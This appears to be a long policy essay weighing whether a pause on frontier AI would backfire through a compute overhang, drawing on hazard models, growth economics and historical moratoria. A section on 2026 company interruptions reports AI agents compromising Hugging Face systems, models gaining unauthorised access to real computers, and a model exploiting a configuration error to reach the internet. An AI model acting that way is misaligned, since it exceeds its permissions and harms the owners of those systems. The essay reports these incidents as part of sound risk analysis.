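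Gan calculates that a 12-month pause followed by this restart lowers risk when safety research is useless, though opponents of a pause would expect this restart to be the dangerous one. Because the research is useless, the pause can't help by giving researchers time. The wait adds 0.0282 of cumulative hazard because the lab's existing system stays in use, but the lab then spends less time at every later level, which removes 0.201. Cumulative hazard therefore falls by 0.173, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 per cent.

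So in this version of the model, catch-up makes the pause safer. The lab spends more time with weak, fairly safe systems and less with powerful, dangerous ones, and hurrying adds no extra step hazard. This is nearly the reverse of Belrose's argument, because here researchers learn nothing from the months near the end, which only add exposure.

Whether a pause raises or lowers the risk depends on when it starts. The risk it avoids changes little with the starting date, but the risk it adds during the wait grows as the paused system becomes more dangerous. The two are equal for a pause that starts in month 12.8 of the 18, and a later pause raises the overall risk. If the whole period takes 36 months at full speed, the break-even point moves to month 30, and a pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2.3 percentage points instead of 4.7.

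It also matters that danger rises with capability. If every system were equally dangerous to have around, any pause would do harm, because the lab would still finish later than without one.

Changing the 75 per cent figure would not change the month in which the loss from waiting and the later gain balance, because it scales both by the same factor. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 10 per cent, the same pause would lower it to about 8.8 per cent.

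A steady slowdown doesn't have this advantage. Gan considers a rule that reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, leaves 7.7 per cent for capability research, and extends the 18 months to 30. If safety research is useless, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer at every level.

By the same formula, racing would also lower the risk, because a lab that moved computing power from customers to capability research would spend less time at every level. If safety research is useless and step hazard doesn't depend on speed, both an early pause and a race are safer than the present course. A pause late in the period does harm while a race still helps, as the parity objection predicts.

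### When moving faster is more dangerous

These results assume that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. Gan points out that if it rose more than proportionally, faster catch-up could add risk, and calls this "the overhang worry."

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study how the speed of technological progress affects the chance that humanity survives. For danger that comes from progress itself, which they call transition risk, they make the hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). To find the danger of crossing a given stretch of technology, one multiplies the hazard by the time the crossing takes. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ and halves the time, so it multiplies the danger of the crossing by 2^(ζ−1). Without any policy response, the effect of going faster depends on ζ:

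- If ζ is below 1, going faster lowers the total danger.
- If ζ is exactly 1, speed makes no difference. This is Gan's assumption.
- If ζ is above 1, going faster raises the total danger. In the worked example ζ is 2.

The overhang argument against pausing therefore works only if ζ is above 1 or fast progress is worse for some other reason. Gan doesn't work out how far above 1 ζ must be, but it can be calculated from Gan's scenario. If ζ is 2 and the danger at full speed is unchanged, the lab's faster progress after a 12-month pause at the start adds about 0.287 of step hazard and removes only 0.201 of state hazard. Waiting adds another 0.0282, so cumulative hazard rises by about 0.114 and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to about 78 per cent. The pause leaves the risk unchanged when ζ is about 1.6, but nobody has measured ζ for AI.

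Setting ζ to 2 also makes racing harmful in this scenario. If the lab moves r times as fast through some level, it multiplies the step hazard there by r and divides the state hazard by r. The two hazards are equal at full speed, where r is 1, so their sum is proportional to r + 1/r, which is smallest at that speed. Any change of speed then increases the total risk, so someone who accepted all these assumptions could oppose both a pause and a race.

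But that conclusion depends on assuming that state and step hazard are equal at full speed. If step hazard made up two thirds of the danger, the safest speed would be about 71 per cent of full speed, and if it made up one third, about 141 per cent. Someone who wants to keep the present speed would need evidence about this split, and it is fair to use the reversal test to ask for it.

### What the growth models imply for acceleration

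Trammell and Aschenbrenner view speed more favourably than most people who worry about AI. They first consider a hazard that depends only on the current level of technology. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain eventually, so speeding up can't make it more likely. If the hazard falls far enough for survival to be possible, speeding up shortens the dangerous period. Either way, faster progress doesn't raise the total risk, even if it makes the next few years more dangerous.

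Stopping for good is the worst choice in this model, because humanity would face some danger forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Life might be safer at first, but humanity would have to go through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

If all the danger comes from transitions, permanent stagnation is the safest path, because humanity never goes through the remaining transitions. A temporary pause delays them, so it lowers transition risk only if people later go through them more slowly or more carefully.

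Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a government that can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. As people become richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so the government spends more on safety, and risk may first rise and then fall. Growth brings the safer period closer, and the prospect of a richer future gives people more reason to be careful now.

This response can outweigh a ζ above 1. Once the government has begun to restrict risky technology, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk as long as

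ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

Here γ and β are both above 1. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption reduces the hazard. If γ is 2, the limit is above 2, so a brief acceleration would lower the risk even with the squared danger in the worked example. Until the government starts imposing restrictions, the limit is 1, as it is without policy.

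The acceleration in these models applies to every technology that affects the risk, including protective ones, so this is not a case for racing to build AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that speeding up vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may well do more good than speeding up or slowing down everything. A pause on frontier AI is also selective, since medicine, security and the study of existing AI systems can continue.

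They also give an example in which speeding up is disastrous because safety measures improve over time regardless of how fast technology advances. The hazard at time t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and survival is impossible. Soares's argument about serial research has much the same structure.

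Finally, the results about government assume optimal policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that slowing technology can lower cumulative risk only if a policy failure is bad enough and lasts long enough to outweigh the benefit of growth. Many people who want a pause believe AI policy is failing in this way. The particular model also assumes that one sacrifice can make several experiments safer at once. This assumption is reasonable for monitoring sewage for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

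A newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), says in its abstract that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage from this version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate may be finite if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive".

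An opponent of both a permanent halt and an unlimited race can cite this result, since it puts the safest speed somewhere between zero and infinity. It doesn't show that today's speed is close to the safest one, because half or twice today's speed would also fall in that range.

### How productive safety research changes the answer

The scenarios so far have mostly assumed that safety research is useless, which is the worst case for a pause. Gan finds much larger benefits from delay when research works. In that scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, an estimate that again comes from the AI Futures Project's judgments.

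A month's delay is worth taking if what researchers learn removes more future hazard than the month adds. Write m for the knowledge gained in a month, A for the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w for the monthly hazard of standing still. The benefit of a short pause, per month, is then

mA − w

A pause at the start of the period reduces cumulative hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The benefit shrinks as the lab advances, because the system that a pause would freeze becomes more dangerous and less danger remains for new knowledge to prevent. After month 15.9, a pause at the usual level of safety effort increases cumulative hazard.

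Early months are worth more than late ones in this model, whereas Belrose thinks researchers learn most from advanced systems. Gan tests something like Belrose's view by assuming that research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and that half of what researchers know becomes useless as AI advances. If both are true, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. Pausing then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, only slightly more than the 44.8 points from an immediate pause. If research becomes more productive but old knowledge stays useful, pausing at once is still best.

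After these pauses, development replays its old path, so there is no catch-up. Gan also simulates a pause that starts in month 1.5 and moves capability researchers' computing power to safety, after which the lab resumes with its usual research share. The probability of catastrophe is 20 per cent with that pause, compared with 15 per cent for an otherwise similar pause that comes at the start and ends in a replay. In this comparison, catch-up removes some of the pause's benefit, but far from all of it.

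The lab can reduce the risk further by using the chips that accumulate during the pause for safety. If it devotes all its computing power to safety research for a year, and then repeats its old path while putting all the computing power it can spare into safety, the probability of catastrophe falls to 2 per cent. Customers, however, get no service for 30 months. Somebody also has to stop the lab from using the extra chips to catch up, and Gan assumes that the lab obeys.

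The design of a slowdown also matters. The table below shows how much each of five rules lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent. Gan adjusts each rule separately for each column so that the longest delay to any milestone is always 12 months. A minus sign means the rule raises the probability.

| Rule | Research as productive as in the scenario | Research a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
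| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | 58.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Pause, with research computing moved to safety | 54.8 points | 20.8 points |
| Pause, with all computing used for customers | 12.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Limit on the monthly hazard | 10.5 points | −24.5 points |
| Only older models allowed for AI research | 6.8 points | −12.1 points |

The minimum shares are a form of pacing, and they do about as well as a pause when the freed computing power goes to safety. The limit on monthly hazard does badly because it slows the lab mainly near the end, so the lab spends many months with its most dangerous systems. Keeping each month's danger low doesn't help if there are too many such months. In this model, delay late in the period is generally risky unless research becomes much more productive by then or the danger continues after the period ends.

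According to Gan, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses the same basic comparison between the safety gained by waiting and the exposure it adds. Bostrom also considers several phases of development, and finds that a later pause can be worth more because stronger systems make safety research more productive. This fits his advice to hurry first and pause later, although that advice also rests partly on benefits of an early arrival that a model of catastrophes alone leaves out.

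Bostrom separately warns that an overhang could make a pause backfire. The comparison mA − w omits this risk, at least in Gan's version, because the lab resumes at its old pace. Accounting for a rebound would require subtracting the extra danger of crossing the later levels faster, which again depends on ζ. The advice on timing therefore doesn't support the claim that an overhang would make a pause harmful on balance.

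### Growing compute during a pause between rivals

Unused chips can also cause problems before a pause ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two rival countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to stop advancing AI while they continue safety research. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as it got closer.

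During a mutual pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but both countries' computing power keeps growing. A follower that secretly restarted after 12 months would need 8.61 months to reach the leader's frozen level, while one that restarted after 24 months would need 5.74. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the cheating and respond. An inspection system that takes ten months to catch a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

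Gan then asks how long both countries would prefer to keep the agreement. More frequent monitoring can make up for a shorter warning time, but it costs more, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains from cooperating. In one example, the agreement can last through month 18.9. If both countries commit to the same verified safety research, it can last until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8.

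These dates depend on invented values for what each country gains and loses, and on the assumption that overtaking a paused rival is decisive. In the same scenario, a follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause would pass the level at which the leader paused, but the leader would still finish first after restarting. Cheating would benefit the follower only if it could do something important with a temporary lead.

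This gives opponents of long pauses an argument that doesn't depend on progress jumping when the pause ends. It doesn't support racing, because in a race there is no agreement to protect. It also supports including chips in the agreement. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks only because its research capacity grows, so if that growth stopped, the leader's warning time would stop shrinking.

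## Whether other technologies jumped ahead after an interruption

The harm an overhang could do depends on how strongly AI progress catches up after a pause, and modelers can only assume a figure for that. The history of other technologies might give a better idea. Wars have interrupted some, governments have banned others, and scientists have sometimes agreed to stop their own research. If progress usually returned quickly to its old path afterwards, it would be reasonable to expect the same of AI.

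### A search for past overhangs

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for technologies that had jumped ahead after an interruption, and published the results in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. Each technology had to depend heavily on some input, as AI depends on chips and a fast car depends on its engine. Something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, also had to stop its progress while the input kept improving. Heninger excluded pauses caused by technical difficulties, because progress after engineers solve a hard problem may be quite different from progress after a government lifts a ban.

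Heninger used two collections of data. The first, the Performance Curve Database, has 135 entries, most of which track a product's cost and production volume. The second contains 21 case studies from AI Impacts' research on sudden jumps in technology. Heninger searched several hundred graphs for a steady trend followed by a flat stretch and then a rapid climb back to the trend, and tried to find the cause whenever this pattern appeared. Heninger also considered technologies that governments had banned and later made fully legal again.

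The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963, but it was then extremely rapid for two years because of the jet engine. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963.

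Even so, the record didn't quite return to the trend of the 1920s and 1930s, and another pause followed. The timing also makes the case a poor match for an AI pause. The war ended in 1945, so for most of those 24 years people were free to try for the record but lacked a good enough engine. The jump came when better engines became available, which is more like a country suddenly gaining access to better chips than a government lifting a ban on using them. Heninger adds that few people put much money into the record. If it had mattered more, someone might have built a jet car sooner, and progress would have been smoother.

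The capacity of optical cables fits the expected shape better, because it stalled and then returned fully to its old trend. But the stall came from the technology itself. Each new generation of cable usually needed one big design change, while the fourth needed three at once and so arrived late. Progress in particle accelerators similarly slowed as each design reached its limits and sped up when physicists found a new one.

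Prohibition is a better test in one way, because the United States banned alcohol in 1920 and completely reversed the ban in 1933. American industry improved a lot in between, and other countries kept making alcohol, so producers should have been able to restart with much cheaper methods. Heninger couldn't find comparable cost data from before and after. People drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in costs, but the Great Depression was under way in 1933 and may have reduced drinking.

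Heninger concludes that there are no good examples of overhang in other technologies. Many of the graphs show pauses followed by growth at a similar or slower rate. One reader objected that the land speed record looks like an example and would have preferred a summary such as "0 matched, 1 barely".

This evidence is hard to weigh because Heninger doesn't say how many of the graphs contain an outside interruption during which an input kept improving. Finding only one partial rebound among fifty such graphs would be strong evidence that catch-up is rare, but finding one among three would be very weak evidence.

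Heninger suggests several reasons why technologies might rarely catch up after an interruption. One is that a ban scares off investors and skilled people, and although the investors may return quickly once it ends, the skilled people return more slowly. Another is that an input the technology relies on improves less when one of its main customers stops buying it. These are reasons to expect a slow recovery even if a government lifts a ban completely.

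Heninger's remaining reason is that governments seldom lift bans completely. When a ban is due to expire, the coalition that won it usually still exists, while the industry that opposed it has become poorer. Heninger cites research by Zach Freitas-Groff, who found that about 40 per cent of the policies American states decided in close referendums were still in force a century later, though most were not. But if governments rarely lift bans completely, there have been few chances to see what happens when they do. This may explain why Heninger found so few rebounds, but it gives no reason to think that lifting an AI pause all at once would be safe.

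### Warships and nuclear power

The best counterexample came from a commenter on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. After the Washington Naval Conference in the early 1920s, the main naval powers limited their warships until 1936, while aircraft improved greatly. By the commenter's count, the United States carrier fleet then grew about eightfold during the Second World War, from seven large carriers and one small one to the equivalent of about 61 large ones.

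Heninger found figures that seemed to show an overhang after the naval treaties for the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for any other great power. A naval blogger then persuaded Heninger that the figures were unreliable, since some were wrong by a factor of about ten. Heninger also argued that the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation. Another commenter made a similar point, that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, and wouldn't have had more than 30 large carriers in 1945 if there had been neither treaties nor a war. The war therefore took the fleet far beyond the path it would have followed without the treaties, rather than just back to it.

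The example is still relevant to AI. The commenter who raised it thought an AI pause would probably end because of a war, and that countries would then develop AI as fast as they could. In that case, capabilities might rise very quickly, even if companies would catch up only slowly in peacetime.

Nuclear power is Heninger's example of an industry where hardly anyone expects an overhang. American nuclear plants were getting steadily cheaper to build in the 1960s until, in Heninger's account, stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of nuclear power think looser rules could cut costs by a factor of ten, back to their 1960s level. They don't expect the millionfold drop that would return costs to the old trend line.

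This comparison is somewhat unfair. Heninger fits the trend to only four years, 1963 to 1966, and it could hardly have continued for six decades, since materials alone set a minimum cost for a reactor. Heninger accepts that it probably wouldn't have continued. Advocates' expectations are also only indirect evidence about what would happen.

A commenter thought that nuclear power does have an overhang of reactor designs. Engineers have developed several generations of better reactors, but utilities have built very few. If the government held nuclear power to the same safety standards as other energy sources, the commenter would expect slow growth at first, while companies rebuilt the workforce and factories, and faster growth later. Costs still wouldn't fall to where they would have been if the stricter rules had never existed.

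The rules are still in place, so nobody knows whether this is right. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear plants to supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, but their share has stayed at about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. Nuclear power is good evidence that regulation can hold back one industry for decades while others progress, but not of how fast that industry would recover if the rules were lifted.

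### Whether AI is more like a racing car

A commenter on the AI Impacts site gave probably the best reason to doubt that these cases apply to AI. Many technologies advance only as fast as people research them directly, so if the research stops, there is little to catch up with afterwards. But the main limit on AI may be computing power, which the commenter expects to keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier AI development pauses.

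The land speed record supports this reply. It is the only case in Heninger's study where the missing input clearly came from another industry, and the only one where progress jumped after an outside interruption. Another commenter pointed out that AI researchers have often used new hardware to beat the best previous results with methods that the old hardware couldn't run.

But the builders of record-breaking cars bought hardly any of the world's jet engines, so engine makers had no reason to care whether those builders stopped. AI companies matter much more to chip makers. Heninger notes that tensor processing units are designed specifically for AI and have no other market, so a pause could slow the improvement of chips too.

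The reply also requires that computing power is most of what labs would be missing after a pause. Suppose half of AI progress comes from more computing power and half from what researchers learn by building frontier systems. If chips keep improving at their usual rate during a pause but the learning stops, labs can recover only half of the lost progress when the pause ends. If chips improve at half their usual rate, labs can recover only a quarter. In the second case, by the simple arithmetic used earlier, a pause would do net harm only if a month of research with the later systems were worth more than four months with today's.

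These numbers are invented, and AI may depend on computing power much more than it does in this example. Still, the commenter's reply seems to justify expecting more catch-up in AI than in most other technologies, though it doesn't show that the catch-up would be nearly complete.

### Moratoria that ended and moratoria that didn't

Matthew Barnett, who warned in 2023 that capabilities could jump after a pause, divides past moratoria into those that soon ended and those that became indefinite. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, is in the first group. The National Academy of Sciences could not enforce it, but according to Heninger, the Academy was influential enough that scientists complied.

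In 1975, a conference at Asilomar replaced the moratorium with bans on some experiments and strict guidelines for others. The National Institutes of Health made following the guidelines a condition of funding. Some of them have since become looser, but Heninger says the rules are still stricter than before 1974. If an AI pause ended the same way, labs would resume under new rules, which might limit how fast they could use any chips that had piled up.

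The table includes Barnett's other examples and the cases discussed above.

| Interruption | Did it end? | Did progress catch up? |
|---|---|---|
| Land speed records, from 1939 | Yes | Partly, in two years from 1963 |
| Alcohol production in the US, 1920 | Yes, completely | No sign of it, but no cost data |
| Warship limits, 1920s | Yes, in 1936 | The US fleet grew quickly, but because of a war |
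| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes, with strict guidelines afterwards | Unknown |
| Genetic screening in the US (partial), 2013 | Yes | Unknown |
| Research that makes pathogens more dangerous, 2014 | Yes | Unknown |
| Nuclear tests above ground, 1958 | No, a treaty banned them in 1963 | See below |
| Human cloning and inheritable gene editing | No, in many countries | Untested |
| New US nuclear plants, from the 1970s | No, the strict rules remain | Untested |
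| German nuclear power, 2011 | No, it became part of a phase-out | Untested |

Most of these cases can't show whether a technology caught up after an interruption, either because the restriction never ended or because there is no measure of progress to compare before and after. The recombinant DNA moratorium would be a weak test even with good data, because it lasted only a year or so, too short for an input to improve much.

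The moratorium on nuclear tests broke down before the treaty made it permanent. The Soviet Union was testing again by 1961, when it detonated the most powerful bomb in history. This looks more like a rush after a pause than anything in biology does. But as with the American carriers, the likely cause was rivalry between governments, and it isn't clear that better inputs contributed much.

### How fear of a jump could prolong a pause

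Barnett thinks that an AI pause could easily become indefinite. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy, after the Fukushima accident, was supposed to last three months. Nobody can currently prove that an advanced AI system is safe, so a government that demanded proof might have to wait decades. People who fear for their jobs could also campaign to keep a pause that others had introduced for safety. Barnett put the chance of open-ended restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years at 10 to 50 per cent.

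The overhang adds to this, because people who expect a jump may become more reluctant to end a pause the longer it lasts. They might keep extending it, or lift it only very slowly. Barnett thinks the result could be much the same as an indefinite ban.

If this is right, fear of an overhang partly reduces the danger, because a government that expects a jump will probably take steps to prevent it. Heninger and Barnett agree that temporary bans tend to last, and Heninger concludes that overhangs are less dangerous. Barnett concludes that pauses are more dangerous and counts this as a reason against them, because he thinks an indefinite ban would sacrifice enormous benefits and might eventually require a global police state. Someone who wants a very long halt might welcome a ban that lasts.

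Barnett's argument also avoids the parity objection. A person who opposes a pause because it might never end has no obvious reason to want AI to develop faster than it does now.

But a government can keep extending a pause only while its rivals do the same. If one of them breaks the agreement, the others may feel forced to resume at full speed, even if they fear a jump. The rebound could then be strongest when a pause collapses, and weak or absent when governments choose to end it.

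### The AI companies' own interruptions

In 2026 two leading AI companies interrupted some of their own training. During OpenAI tests in July, AI agents compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It explained the decision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

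Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time the paper was published on 31 August.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the large run. The restarted run was for future versions of Astra, so it can't explain the release, even though the timing could easily look like catch-up. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president calls the model a "generational leap", and the company describes the training run behind it as its largest ever. Anthropic released its Fable 5.1 model at about the same time, and *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that the company had probably finished training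 it well before.

The interruptions were too short to show much. If the price-performance of chips doubles every two and a half years, it improves by about 1 per cent in two weeks. Even if OpenAI had caught up completely, it would have regained only two weeks of progress, and companies often move release dates by more than that for ordinary reasons.

The companies also kept using their chips. OpenAI continued smaller training runs, and *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued too. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a shift of resources towards safety. So there is little reason to think much unused computing power built up.

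OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and training restarted on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also scrapped a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Nobody outside the company knows what it would have released by then without the interruptions, so we can't tell from the new model whether OpenAI caught up.

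How OpenAI restarted is more informative. After the July incident, the company reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume, and added monitoring that uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it checks. OpenAI also described "great cost and delays to frontier research". As with recombinant DNA, work resumed under stricter rules, which would tend to slow any rebound.

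An earlier episode at Anthropic shows how a rebound could be misread. In April the company froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of them and fixed those before using them again. If training had gone faster afterwards, the repairs could have been the reason, but an observer who saw only the results might have attributed the speedup to an overhang.

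### What weak catch-up means for each side

Heninger thinks that if a government lifts an AI pause at all, progress will probably resume at a similar or slower rate. This is a reasonable starting point, though AI's dependence on computing power makes it less certain than it would be for most technologies. Heninger's view is a problem for opponents of a pause such as Belrose, whose argument requires a strong rebound. They can answer that AI is different, but they then need evidence about AI's own inputs, because the history of other technologies provides little support for a strong rebound.

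Advocates of a pause who rely on this history no longer need to object that the overhang argument would also justify speeding AI up. If technologies make up little of the lost progress after an interruption, that is already a reason to doubt that a pause would do net harm.

Weak catch-up after interruptions also undermines the argument for racing to use up an overhang. Racing would bring dangerous AI sooner in order to avoid a jump, which is a bad tradeoff if the jump would have been small. In Heninger's data, sudden jumps in technology more often followed accelerating growth than a pause. This doesn't support the idea that hurrying makes progress smoother, though it doesn't prove that acceleration causes jumps.

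For people who oppose a pause mainly because they want AI's benefits, the same history strengthens the case against pausing. If progress doesn't catch up afterward, a five-year pause could delay new medicines by the full five years, or longer if investors and researchers leave the field.

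## How much unused compute exists, and how fast it could be absorbed

History gives little reason to expect a strong rebound after a pause, but AI may be an exception because it depends so heavily on computing power. Assessing the parity objection requires measuring how much computing power is unused now and how much more would go unused during a pause. The present amount matters because speeding up AI can only reduce an overhang that already exists. If the present overhang is small and a pause would create a large one, someone can consistently oppose both pausing AI and speeding it up.

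### The gap that exists now

OpenAI used to train each numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times as much computing power as the one before. To keep this up, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 arithmetic operations for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. GPT-4.5 had used only about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, so GPT-5 was probably more than a factor of ten below the old trend.

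Other companies did much the same. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or about 56-fold over the same period, but the largest models weren't the best ones.

A lack of chips doesn't explain this. Epoch AI attributes it to techniques that researchers developed around September 2024 for "reasoning models". These made post-training, the training that follows pretraining, so productive that a lab could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training matches an older one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI probably didn't yet know how to apply the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and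 competition left it little time to learn.

Bigger pretraining runs would probably still have improved language models in 2025. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, using eight language models that Meta released within eight months in 2024. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that estimate predicts. Labs left some possible gains unused that year because they had found cheaper ways to improve their models.

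OpenAI's budget gives a rough upper limit on those gains. Epoch AI estimates, from uncertain figures in press reports, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. A final training run costing $200 million to $500 million would be 4 to 10 per cent of the 2024 figure. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Putting all of that year's research compute into one run could have made the run 10 to 25 times as large.

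That would have been strange, because labs learn from experiments how to make a large run worthwhile. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute and didn't clearly beat the best models from other companies. By the AI Impacts definition, which counts only compute that labs could quickly turn into more capable systems, the gap in 2025 was probably well below a factor of ten.

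Leicht's claim that there is "little to no" compute overhang therefore seems somewhat too strong for 2025, though it may fit the present better. Epoch AI warned in September 2025 that companies were still building data centres while their training runs hardly grew, so scaling "could come back with a vengeance". It also predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since described the run behind GPT-6 Astra as its largest ever, so competition has probably closed part of the gap without anyone choosing to race for safety reasons.

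Shortages also support Leicht's view. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* treats graphics processors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as standard examples of scarce goods. When chips, memory or electricity are short, companies have a strong reason to keep what they have running. But a chip in use may be running experiments or processing customers' queries rather than training the most capable model its owner could build, and the owner could move it to a training run.

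Some chips in Asia are idle. The US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and the region now has more capacity than it can use, according to press reports summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it can't get enough advanced chips. The unused capacity is literally an overhang, and much of it could disappear within weeks if the rules changed. It is also a small example of how restricting AI companies could leave existing chips unused.

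So there is probably only a small training overhang for racing to close, and ordinary competition is already closing it. This weakens premise 3 of the parity objection for training overhangs. It doesn't address the inference overhang, which racing wouldn't remove anyway.

### Whether automated research makes the gap irrelevant

One critic of Leicht's essay argued that the size of the overhang hardly matters, because once AI systems take over research from people, progress will speed up so much that any effect of spare chips will be tiny in comparison.

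This is a good reason not to feel safe just because today's overhang is small. But it gives us much less reason to ignore the overhang a pause would create, because automated researchers run on chips and use them for experiments, so having more chips makes them faster.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, gives figures for this effect under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. The two countries would pause software progress around 2030, on the brink of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. They would keep building data centres, so total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion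 that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

Unused algorithms would accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies can research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned algorithms almost at once.

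Some people doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion, because automated researchers might run short of compute for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls this the best objection, but suggests that the shortage wouldn't stop the process until its late stages. If the objection is right, a compute overhang is more dangerous, because a 100-fold increase in chips during a pause could allow an explosion that otherwise wouldn't have happened.

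How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI is without a pause. Forethought compares someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone with someone who expects no explosion and a 10 per cent risk of extinction. The prospect of a faster explosion could greatly raise the second person's estimate of the risk, but it can barely raise the first's. Belrose is fairly optimistic about gradual progress, which helps explain why overhangs matter so much in Belrose's case against a pause.

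Forethought leans towards stopping the construction of data centres and chip factories and letting software advance slowly, and it doesn't conclude that anyone should race. Its main reason is that this approach is easier to reverse. Countries can build more compute later if that turns out to be safer, but few governments would agree to destroy chips they already had. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that large models whose reasoning people can read are probably safer than small, highly optimised ones.

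### What a three-year pause would add

Logan estimated that a three-year pause would bring a factor of 64 from chips, 64 from algorithms and 8 from spending, for a combined factor of about 32,000. The chip figure was much too high, and more recent measurements also change the other two.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, a dollar buys 2.9 times as much computing after three years, compared with 2.3 times at Belrose's rate.

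*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithmic progress multiplies the effect of a given amount of compute by about 3.5 each year, or 43 over three years. Carlsmith cites a range in which the compute needed halves every 5 to 14 months, which works out to a factor of 6 to 147 over the same three years.

Logan assumed that spending would double every year, which was cautious because the largest runs had been growing about threefold a year. OpenAI's spending on research compute grew 1.8-fold between 2024 and 2025. Its total compute stock, worth over $15 billion, has been growing about 2.2-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Over three years, these rates compound to factors of 5.8 and 10.6, so Logan's factor of 8 still looks reasonable.

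| Input | Logan's factor | Factor at current rates | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
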